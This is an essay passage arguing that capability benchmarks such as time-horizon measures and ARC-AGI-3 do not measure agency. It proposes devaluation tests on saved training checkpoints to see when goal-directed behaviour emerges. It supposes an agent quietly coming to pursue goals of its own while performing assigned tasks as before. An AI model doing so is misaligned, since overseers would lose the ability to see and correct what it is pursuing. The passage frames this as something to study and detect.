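All these measures track capability, meaning what a system can get done, and capability can rise without any change in agency. If a model stops making arithmetic mistakes, it will finish longer tasks even if it selects its actions as before. A longer time horizon is related to agency, because a task lasting many hours usually requires a system to keep working towards the same result, but a well-trained habit could produce some of that persistence. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to measuring agency, since the AI has to discover what its goal is, yet a high score doesn't show whether it would stop pursuing a result that had lost its value.

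Agency could also change without affecting these scores. An agent might come to pursue goals of its own more consistently while doing the tasks people set it just as well as before, which is the kind of change Soares's argument is about.

Researchers could look for such a change directly. The intermediate forms between apes and humans are extinct, but AI companies can save copies of a model throughout its training. Researchers could run a devaluation test on each copy to find out whether the model's actions came to depend on its goals gradually or within a short stretch of training. They could then repeat the training with different random seeds to see whether the change happened the same way each time.
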